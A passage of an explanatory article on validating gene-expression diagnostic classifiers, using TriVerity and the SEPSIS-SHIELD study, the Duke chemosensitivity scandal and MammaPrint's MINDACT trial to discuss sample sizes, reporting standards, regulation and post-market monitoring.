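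**Replacing genes.** Ten of the original 29 genes, which came from academic research, didn't amplify in laboratory LAMP experiments. The team replaced them, then found that another 11 didn't amplify on Myrna. To replace those, it ranked candidate genes by how much they contributed to predictions and how well their readings agreed with NanoString, then tested them in order until it found ones that amplified. Old microarray data are useful here because they cover thousands of genes, so a team can often try a substitute without recruiting new patients.

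The team tuned its models by five-fold cross-validation, keeping all samples from each study in the same fold. A model that relied on the quirks of particular studies would do badly on the studies left out, and the tuning software would reject it.

With random folds, a model could have scored well by identifying which study a sample came from, because some studies in the collection contributed only one type of patient. One British study contributed 108 patients with sepsis, all with bacterial infections. A Vietnamese study contributed 123 children with dengue, all viral, and an American one contributed 171 children with Kawasaki disease, none of them infected.

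After grouping the folds, the team couldn't calculate a separate AUC for most studies, because those studies didn't include all three classes. It instead pooled the predictions from all the folds and calculated one AUC, which it concedes is arguably biased. Comparing a viral patient from one study with a bacterial patient from another still lets differences between the studies affect the result.

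**Filtering by agreement.** The team also ran the same blood samples on NanoString and Myrna and fed both sets of readings to each candidate model. It discarded any model whose two sets of predicted probabilities had a correlation below 0.92, however accurate the model was. The samples don't need diagnoses for this step, so a fairly small set is enough.

The filter made almost no difference to the best-performing model, logistic regression. Its validation AUC was 0.834 with the filter and 0.833 without, and its correlation between instruments for bacterial infection was 0.94 either way. For a neural network, the filter raised that correlation from 0.89 to 0.94 with almost no change in accuracy. Even when the correlation is high, the instruments may classify the same sample differently, because correlation ignores any fixed offset between them.

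In the final fit, the AUC for infection type, averaged over pairs of classes, was 0.886 in cross-validation and 0.833 on 679 validation samples measured on Myrna. The AUC for severity fell from 0.886 to 0.793. The team attributes the drops to the change of platform and differences between the patients, including children in the severity training set.

The company then added the validation samples to the training data instead of keeping them for testing, because it wanted the final weights to reflect the new instrument. The share of final training samples for infection type that came from Myrna works out to about 14%. This left the company no data to test the locked classifiers, so the 0.833 describes an earlier version.

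### Do more complicated models transfer better?

Late in development, the team compared seven algorithms for infection type:

| Algorithm | Cross-validation AUC | Validation AUC | Correlation between platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Logistic regression | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
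| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian process | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The validation AUCs are close, and their confidence intervals overlap. The algorithms differed much more in how well their predictions agreed when the same blood was run on two instruments, a difference that was almost undetectable in cross-validation. Predictions from the two tree methods agreed less well than those from logistic regression, perhaps because the trees use fixed cut-offs.

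Two newer approaches are meant to reduce the number of diagnosed patients needed for retraining. In one, researchers pretrain a model on a large collection of samples, often without diagnoses, to learn general patterns, and then adapt it to a disease using a smaller set. The other, domain adaptation, trains a classifier on the old data while making its internal representations of the old and new samples similar. Like batch correction, domain adaptation can erase real differences if the new clinic has far fewer cases.

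Either approach should have to beat logistic regression, trained on the same patients, in a cohort that neither model has seen.

### The SEPSIS-SHIELD study

Liesenfeld, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested the locked version of TriVerity in the SEPSIS-SHIELD study, reported in *Clinical validation of an AI-based blood testing device for diagnosis and prognosis*. Between March 2020 and May 2024, they recruited 1,441 adults with a suspected acute infection or suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 21 emergency departments in the United States and one in Europe. Of these patients, 1,222 had valid results. For the first three years, two reference laboratories tested frozen blood, and in the last phase the hospitals tested fresh blood themselves.

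No laboratory test can establish for certain who has an infection, so doctors who didn't know the TriVerity results reviewed each patient's records. For the 729 patients they were certain about, the test had an AUC of 0.83 for bacterial infection and 0.91 for viral infection. Across all 1,222 patients, including the doubtful cases, the figures fell to 0.76 and 0.83. A doctor who orders the test is often unsure, so the lower figures may be closer to its accuracy in practice, although some of the drop must come from the reviewers' mistakes. Ljubomir Buturović, who led the work on the algorithm, says in Digital Health and Patient Safety Platform's *Only as Good as Human Consensus* that even a perfect AUC would only mean matching the experts.

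For bacterial infection, the test did better in the 729 patients than three common blood measurements: white-cell count (AUC 0.76), C-reactive protein (0.74) and procalcitonin (0.71). The severity classifier had an AUC of 0.78 among 1,120 patients, 122 of whom needed a ventilator, drugs to raise their blood pressure or new dialysis within seven days. Lactate, a routine blood test, did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.76. The developers had trained the severity classifier to predict death within 30 days, so the study tested it on a related but different outcome.

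TriVerity's thresholds performed about as well in SEPSIS-SHIELD as in the company's internal validation. The test sorts each score into one of five bands, and each band has a likelihood ratio, the number by which a result multiplies the odds of disease. For bacterial infection, the ratio for "Very High" was 7.6 in the internal validation and 8.0 in SEPSIS-SHIELD, and the ratio for "Very Low" was 0.08 in both. These thresholds did much better than the locked thresholds in Angelakis's nine cohorts, possibly in part because TriVerity's final fit included samples from the target instrument.

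The table shows what the bacterial bands meant for the 729 patients, of whom 63% had a bacterial infection. The last column applies the same likelihood ratios to a hospital where only 20% of patients have one.

| Bacterial score | Infected | Not infected | Share infected | Share infected at 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | 165 | 12 | 93% | 67% |
| High | 107 | 25 | 81% | 38% |
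| Moderate | 90 | 46 | 66% | 22% |
| Low | 85 | 92 | 48% | 12% |
| Very Low | 13 | 94 | 12% | 2% |

Almost half the patients with a "Low" score had a bacterial infection, although the suggested interpretation of that score is that it rules one out. A doctor in a department like these could not safely withhold antibiotics on a "Low" result alone. Buturović says hospitals using the test have so far not seen a prevalence very different from the study's, and that any hospital that does will have to adjust its calculations.

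### Does the test help patients?

Liesenfeld and colleagues estimate that TriVerity could have prevented many wrong decisions about antibiotics. Of 103 patients who received antibiotics on the first day without a bacterial infection, 62 had a "Low" or "Very Low" score. Of 33 patients with a bacterial infection who received no antibiotics that day, 24 scored "Moderate" or higher. But 98 of the 460 patients with bacterial infections had a "Low" or "Very Low" score, and some of them might have lost treatment they needed if doctors had followed the test. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the study didn't use the scores to guide care.

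Inflammatix also had a large stake in the results. It sponsored the study, and Liesenfeld and colleagues disclose that the authors include two of its co-founders and several employees with stock options. All the principal investigators' institutions received research support for the study. The reviewing doctors did not know the scores, which gives some protection against bias, but an independent replication would be more convincing. *Early sepsis recognition*, a pilot with only 60 patients in one emergency department, found a sensitivity and specificity of 95% for bacterial infection in the outermost bands.

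The FDA cleared TriVerity on 10 January 2025 as "substantially equivalent" to a test already on the market. Clearance allows the company to sell the test, but doesn't show that patients do better when doctors use it. Purvesh Khatri, a co-founder of the company, says in Stanford Medicine's *A tool to diagnose sepsis* that hospitals using the test are making faster decisions and admitting substantially fewer patients unnecessarily. He gives no figures, and says that one of the next steps is to show that the test is useful in patient care.

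A trial of TriVerity in clinical use is recruiting emergency department patients with a suspected infection who are waiting outside the main treatment rooms. Decentrialz, a trial directory, lists two sites, in Illinois and Maryland, and describes the trial as non-randomised. According to MedPath's *TriVerity™ for Improved Management of Emergency Department (ED) Patients With Suspected Infections*, the comparison group will be earlier patients from a database, matched on their recorded characteristics. If the new patients do better, either the test or other changes in care since the earlier patients came in could be the reason. Randomly assigning patients or hospitals to the test would distinguish between these explanations.

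## What validation is needed before clinical use?

A gene-expression test needs three kinds of evidence. Analytical validity means that repeat measurements of the same sample agree. Clinical validity means that the results match the patient's condition or predict what later happens to them. Clinical utility means that using the test improves care. When TriVerity went on sale, there was good evidence that its results matched patients' infections, but no trial had shown that patients do better when doctors use it.

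### What evidence each kind of validity needs

To establish analytical validity, a laboratory runs the same samples many times, with different technicians, instruments and reagent lots. It should check how much the final score varies, as well as the individual gene measurements, and include samples near the threshold. Suppose repeat scores for the same sample are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and scores above 0 are positive. A sample with a true score of 2 will almost always test positive, but one with a true score of 0.5 will test negative 16% of the time, and two runs of it will disagree 27% of the time.

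Good agreement on fold changes can't replace this check, because a clinic usually has only one sample from each patient. *The FDA's Experience with Emerging Genomics Technologies* (Xu, Thakkar and colleagues, 2016) describes a project in which 11 laboratories sequenced the same reference samples. Up to 10,000 genes appeared to differ in expression when the team compared results for the same sample from different laboratories using the same platform.

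Establishing a classifier's clinical validity requires external validation in patients with known diagnoses or outcomes. Even an accurate test has no clinical utility if every patient gets the same treatment whatever the result, so establishing utility also requires a comparison with care that doesn't use the test. *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), a report by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, defines clinical utility partly as "evidence of improved measurable clinical outcomes". The ideal evidence is a randomised trial, although stored samples from an earlier trial can sometimes be used instead.

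The Institute of Medicine recommends that researchers first build the classifier, confirm it on independent samples if they can, and lock it, which means recording every computational step and changing nothing afterwards. A certified clinical laboratory then establishes analytical and clinical validity. The test should influence patients' treatment only after that, in a trial of its utility. If the researchers change the test at that stage, they must validate it again. The Institute made these recommendations after Duke University had used tests on patients without completing most of these steps.

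### The Duke University trials

In 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke reported that they could predict which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. They used the NCI60, a panel of about 60 cancer cell lines whose responses to chemotherapy drugs are public. For each drug, they chose the most sensitive and most resistant cell lines, found the genes that differed most between them, and trained a classifier to apply to tumours. The data covered every chemotherapy drug in use, so the method could have been widely useful.

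Doctors at MD Anderson Cancer Center wanted to use a Duke University team's method for predicting chemosensitivity from cell lines, and asked two of the centre's statisticians, Baggerly and Coombes, to look into it. The statisticians worked backwards from the published figures and files to find out what the Duke team had done (*Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, 2009).

| Treatment | What the reanalysis found |
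|---|---|
| Doxorubicin | Sensitive and resistant labels reversed in the training data; only 84 of 122 test samples distinct |
| Cisplatin | 41 of 45 listed genes off by one row; the software did not produce the other four |
| Pemetrexed | Genes off by one row, and labels reversed |
| Two drug combinations for breast cancer | All the arrays for one combination run after those for the other, on a different scanner |
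| Temozolomide | The published figure was the one for cisplatin |

A classifier with reversed labels recommends a drug to the patients least likely to benefit. In the doxorubicin test data, one sample appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times. The Duke team replaced the data file after a correction in the journal, but the new file still had duplicates, six of them with contradictory labels.

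The four unexplained cisplatin genes included ERCC1 and ERCC4, which help to repair DNA. The Duke paper had cited these genes as a sign that the signature made biological sense. Two of the four weren't on the type of chip the team had used.

The formulas for drug combinations were also wrong. For one combination of four drugs, the team added the four probabilities of a response and subtracted their product. If each probability were 0.5, this would give 1.94, but a probability can't exceed 1. If the drugs worked independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 0.94. For the best single prediction in the breast cancer study, the reported AUC was 0.943, but Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348 when they tried to reproduce it.

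By then, three trials were using such tests to choose patients' chemotherapy. The Institute of Medicine gives these figures:

| Trial | Drugs with a test | Patients planned | Patients enrolled by July 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early breast cancer | Doxorubicin, docetaxel | 270 | 56 |
| Advanced lung cancer | Cisplatin | 80 | 47 |
| Early lung cancer | Pemetrexed, vinorelbine | 117 | 24 |

Duke suspended the trials in October 2009, restarted them in February 2010 and suspended them again that July. In the same month, more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics scientists wrote to the director of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) about the tests. All three trials had ended by February 2011.

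Even without the data errors, the tests weren't ready for patients. The team hadn't locked the models before evaluating them, and it used different thresholds for breast and ovarian tumours. It had checked the cisplatin test on ovarian but not lung tumours before using it in a lung cancer trial. The only reported validation of the pemetrexed test used 17 cell lines. Potti wrote in a 2008 grant application that it was probably premature to use the pemetrexed test to sort patients, although a trial was using it for that purpose at the time.

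The usual safeguards also failed. A genomics institute ran the trials outside the cancer centre's normal oversight, and the committee that reviewed their scientific merit apparently relied on journals having accepted the papers. Duke later surveyed 162 researchers who had worked on 40 papers with Potti, and none had raised concerns before Duke contacted them.

The NCI was more careful with a related test for lung cancer relapse. It worried that batch effects might distort the results, so it insisted that the test not be used to direct treatment in a trial it was reviewing. When the NCI later obtained the data and code, it found the model unstable and could not reproduce an earlier check.

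### Errors, misconduct and failure to generalise

The Duke case involved fraud and a classifier that didn't transfer, but also some errors that were probably accidental. An off-by-one error is easy to make in a spreadsheet, and Baggerly and Coombes had seen similar mistakes in other groups' work. They also cite a survey of 18 microarray papers in *Nature Genetics*, which found that the results of ten could not be reproduced even in principle.

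Other problems were not accidental, according to the US government. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) reports that Potti reversed the response status of 24 of 133 people in one dataset and switched the recurrence status of 46 of 89 samples in another. Random guessing would misclassify about 45 of 89 samples, so switching 46 labels is enough to make guessing look nearly perfect. Nine papers on the list were retracted. Potti settled without admitting or denying the findings.

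The method itself also doesn't seem to work. Coombes, Wang and Baggerly, in *Genomic signatures based on the NCI60 cell lines*, applied it to docetaxel and tested the resulting classifier on 24 women with breast cancer. Sensitive and resistant tumours overlapped almost completely. They then trained 200 classifiers, each on 14 randomly chosen cell lines, with seven arbitrarily labelled "sensitive" and seven "resistant". About 74% of these did better than the classifier built from the Duke team's cell lines.

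The Duke software had hidden this failure by analysing the training and test data together, so information from the test patients could leak into the model. When Coombes and colleagues used a newer version that analysed only the training data, the software put every test patient in the same category.

The approach could hardly have worked for cyclophosphamide, because the body has to convert this drug into its active form. The drug therefore has no direct effect on cells in a dish, and the cell lines showed no difference in sensitivity to it.

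Publishing the code and data lets outsiders find errors such as a shifted spreadsheet row. If an independent party holds the patients' outcomes, researchers can't alter them to fit the predictions. Even without data errors or misconduct, a classifier can still fail in new patients, and only a test on new patients will reveal that.

### Designing an external validation

Suppose a company has a 30-gene blood test for a disease that 20% of the people tested will have. The company expects the test to have a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%.

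A company first has to lock the whole pipeline, including the type of blood tube, the instrument, the normalisation, the genes, the weights, the threshold and the rule for rejecting a bad sample. It should run the validation samples on the instrument that clinics will use. The Institute of Medicine recommends that, where feasible, researchers not see the outcomes until they have applied the locked test.

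To avoid a spectrum effect, the study should enrol consecutive patients, meaning everyone who arrives with the relevant symptoms, including people whose diagnosis is doubtful. It should also count the patients for whom the test gives no result. If the test gives no result for 15% of people with the disease and detects 85% of the rest, it finds only 72% of cases.

Several hospitals should take part, each with both cases and controls, and the company should report each hospital's results separately. *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* (Goh, Kabir and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting accuracy separately for easy and hard samples, since a large number of easy samples can hide poor performance on the hard ones.

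The same goes for age, sex, ancestry and stage of disease, because results can vary widely between patient groups. Reliable subgroup results need many patients, though. If the study has 200 cases and 10% come from one group, the estimate of sensitivity in that group has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

The company also needs to check calibration and compare the test with what doctors already use. AUCs are a poor basis for this comparison because they ignore the consequences of errors. A better measure is net benefit:

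net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × p / (1 − p)

Here N is the number of patients and p is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If doctors would treat anyone with a risk above 10%, then p / (1 − p) is 1/9, and one missed case is as bad as nine unnecessary treatments. For 1,000 patients:

| Approach | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
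| Treat everyone | 200 | 800 | 0.111 |
| Existing clinical score, 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity | 170 | 200 | 0.148 |
| Gene test, 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity | 170 | 160 | 0.152 |

The gene test is much better than treating everyone, but the clinical score already provides most of that gain. Compared with the score, the gene test produces 40 fewer false positives per 1,000 patients, which may or may not be worth its price.

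### Why beating chance is too weak

Survival signatures often come with a very small p-value for the difference between high-risk and low-risk patients, but this can mean little. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested three signatures unrelated to cancer: one for the effect of laughter after a meal, one for where on the body skin cells came from, and one for social defeat in mice. All three were significantly associated with survival in 295 Dutch women with breast cancer.

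One study compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. In predicting survival, 28 signatures were not significantly better than the random sets, including 11 that were worse than the typical random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes predicted survival at the usual 5% significance level.

The main reason is that fast-growing tumours are more dangerous and growth affects a large number of genes. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from genes whose activity rises and falls with PCNA, a standard marker of dividing cells, across 36 normal tissues. In the breast tumours, 58% of the genes on the array correlated with this index. When they adjusted for it, most of the signatures' association with survival disappeared.

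Combining many genes also strengthens a weak signal. If each gene's expression has a correlation of only 0.3 with cell division and the rest of its variation is independent noise, the average of 100 such genes has a correlation of 0.95, because most of the noise cancels out. Removing the known cell-division genes doesn't remove the signal, since so many other genes carry it.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, a paper defending another signature, objects that the three unrelated signatures had fairly weak effects and that Venet's team tested them in only one group of patients. It argues that a signature with a real biological basis should work in several groups, while a random one should fail. The criticism is fair for the three examples, but Venet and colleagues repeated the comparison of the 47 signatures in a second group of patients,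 where an even smaller share beat the best 5% of random sets. A random signature that tracks cell division should predict survival wherever cell division does, so it may pass external validation.

*Association between expression of random gene sets and survival* reports the same problem in multiple cancer types, not only breast cancer, and suggests that differences between tumour subtypes may explain it.

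The published signatures may still be useful to doctors, because a signature that mostly measures cell division can still predict relapse. Venet and colleagues were mainly criticising claims about biological mechanisms. But a new signature should outperform both random gene sets of the same size and the measures of tumour growth that pathologists already have. Goh and colleagues recommend the comparison with random sets for classifiers in general. If only one in 1,000 random sets matches a classifier's 90% accuracy, the choice of genes probably matters, but if 900 match it, almost any genes would have worked.

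### How many patients are enough?

The margin of error for sensitivity depends on the number of people with the disease:

margin = 1.96 × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / cases)

At a sensitivity of 85%, this gives:

| Cases | Margin of error | People to test at 20% prevalence | People to test at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 12 points | 185 | 740 |
| 100 | 7 points | 500 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 5 points | 1,000 | 4,000 |
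| 800 | 2.5 points | 4,000 | 16,000 |

The platelet test's independent validation included 37 cases. With that many, an estimated sensitivity of 85% is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 73% to 97%, so the test could miss as many as one case in four or as few as one in 33. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many cases.

Whittle and colleagues suggest a 95% confidence interval no wider than 10 percentage points, which is a margin of 5 points either way. They give separate formulas for other measures, because the numbers differ a great deal. For the company's blood test, with 20% prevalence and an AUC of 0.91, they work out roughly as follows:

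| Measure | People needed for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|
| AUC | 220 |
| Specificity | 310 |
| Sensitivity | 980 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 1,160 |

A study large enough to estimate the AUC can therefore be far too small to show whether the threshold works. Researchers used to find the sample size for estimating the AUC by solving a formula through trial and error. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) shows how to calculate it directly, with the same results.

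Formal guidance on sample size used to consist of rules of thumb, such as at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues consider these only a starting point. They recommend calculating the sample size separately for the ratio of observed to expected cases, the calibration slope, the AUC and net benefit, then using the largest. In their COVID-19 example, estimating the AUC required 347 patients, the observed-to-expected ratio 423 and the calibration slope 949. Narrowing the slope's confidence interval from a width of 0.3 to 0.2 would have required 2,137. If 5% of patients are likely to have missing data, the study should recruit 999 to have complete data on 949.

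These calculations assume that researchers already know roughly how well the test will perform, which the study is meant to find out. If the true sensitivity is 75% rather than 85%, 200 cases give a margin of error of 6 percentage points instead of 5. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) proposes starting from a range of plausible values. A team can then choose a sample size that has, say, a 90% chance of giving a precise enough result.

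*powerROC* (2025), which describes a free online calculator, notes that many external validations are too small to give reliable results.

### MammaPrint, from 78 tumours to a randomised trial

MammaPrint is one of the few microarray signatures tested in a large randomised trial. Researchers at the Netherlands Cancer Institute developed it in 2002 from the tumours of 78 women under 55 whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. They started with about 25,000 genes and kept the 70 that best separated women whose cancer spread within five years from those whose did not.

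A second study that year applied the signature to 295 women, the same group in which Venet and colleagues later tested random genes. Women with a high-risk result developed distant metastases at about five times the rate of the others, but 61 of the 295 had also been in the training set. In a later validation with 302 women from other European hospitals, the high-risk group's rate was only about 2.3 times that of the others. The FDA cleared the test in February 2007 on evidence that it could measure the genes reliably and predict recurrence, before anyone knew whether using it would improve patients' outcomes.

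The MINDACT trial enrolled 6,693 women with early breast cancer and assessed each woman's risk twice, once with MammaPrint and once with ordinary clinical information such as tumour size and grade. Women whose risk was low on both assessments were to have no chemotherapy, and those whose risk was high on both were to have it. If the assessments disagreed, the trial randomly assigned the woman to follow one or the other.

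The most important group was the 1,550 women with high clinical risk but low MammaPrint risk. Among those who had no chemotherapy, 94.7% were alive without distant metastases after five years. The lower end of the confidence interval was 92.5%, just above the 92% threshold the researchers had set in advance for success. The table compares the women in this group by their assigned treatment. The rows by age include only hormone-receptor-positive, HER2-negative cancers.

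| Women | Follow-up | Chemotherapy | No chemotherapy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 years | 95.9% | 94.4% | 1.5 points |
| All | 8 years | 92.0% | 89.4% | 2.6 points |
| Aged 50 or under | 8 years | 93.6% | 88.6% | 5.0 points |
| Over 50 | 8 years | 90.2% | 90.0% | 0.2 points |

This is good evidence that women over 50 with a low MammaPrint risk can skip chemotherapy with little harm. Younger women may lose more by skipping it, possibly because chemotherapy also suppresses the ovaries, which reduces the hormones that help these cancers grow. The age comparison was exploratory, and the trial wasn't large enough to rule out a small benefit from chemotherapy in the group as a whole.

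MammaPrint was much less useful for women whose clinical risk was low. If their MammaPrint risk was high, chemotherapy made little difference to the outcome, so they had no good reason to take the test.

Even this trial had a batch effect. In 2009, a change in the RNA extraction solution shifted the risk results for several months before the laboratory corrected the problem. A change in reagents can therefore alter a classifier's results even when its genes and weights are locked.

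### Reporting standards

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist of 27 items that researchers should report about a prediction model. The items include where the patients came from, how the team handled missing data, how others can obtain or apply the model, and whether it performs differently across groups of patients. *powerROC* points out that researchers must also justify their sample size.

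A paper can report every item on the TRIPOD+AI checklist and still describe a bad study. PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for judging the study itself. It has separate questions for building a model and for evaluating one, covering the patients and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. A reviewer can use it to check, for example, whether the study's patients resemble those who will take the test, or whether information from the evaluation data leaked into training.

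A checklist would not have been enough to stop the Duke trials, because it can't detect switched labels. But a reviewer who asked for the locked model and its threshold would have found that no model had been locked.

### US and European rules

The rules below were in force at the end of 2025. In the United States, a company that sells a test to laboratories generally needs FDA clearance or approval. A laboratory that designs and runs its own test can usually offer it without FDA review. The laboratory must still meet federal standards, which cover the quality of its measurements but not whether the results predict anything useful. The Institute of Medicine warned in 2012 that this route let universities move tests from research into care without review by any outside regulator.

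The FDA issued a rule in May 2024 to phase in its oversight of laboratory-developed tests. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, and the FDA withdrew it that September. A hospital laboratory that retrains a published classifier for its own patients may therefore face less outside scrutiny than a company selling the same test.

For tests that the FDA reviews, a company can ask it to approve a plan for future changes along with the test. The company must state in the plan what it may change, how it will validate each change and what could go wrong. Once the plan is approved, the company can, for instance, retrain the classifier within those limits without a new application. This is a sensible compromise between never changing a test and changing it without oversight, as long as each new version has its own validation data.

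The European Union has regulated such tests under its In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation since May 2022, with transition periods for older products. Most cancer tests fall into the second-highest risk class, so an independent body must assess them before they are sold. The manufacturer must show that the measured genes are linked to the disease, that the measurements are reliable and that the results match patients' conditions, but it doesn't have to prove that using the test helps patients live longer or better.

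European hospitals can make and use their own tests if they meet certain conditions, including having a quality system and publishing a declaration, but they can't sell the tests to others. The EU's AI Act adds duties for tests that both use AI and need an independent assessment. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties and simplifying the diagnostic rules, so developers need to check which version applies.

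### Monitoring a test in use

In Europe, manufacturers must keep collecting evidence on how a test performs after it goes on sale. In the United States, they must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their product. A slow drift in a classifier's scores may not visibly cause any of these, so laboratories need their own checks.

One simple check is to track the share of positive results. If a laboratory tests 200 patients a month and 20% are normally positive, the monthly share will usually fall between about 14% and 26%. A month with 30% needs an explanation, which could be a new reagent or a real change in the patients.

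Running the same stored control samples with every batch helps to show whether a rise in patients' scores comes from a laboratory problem or a change in the patients. If the controls' scores have risen too, the problem is probably in the laboratory, which should stop reporting results until it has found the cause. If they haven't, the patients may have changed, and the laboratory should compare recent results with confirmed diagnoses. Controls matter even more for a test that predicts relapse within five years, because patients' outcomes are known too late to give timely warning of a problem.
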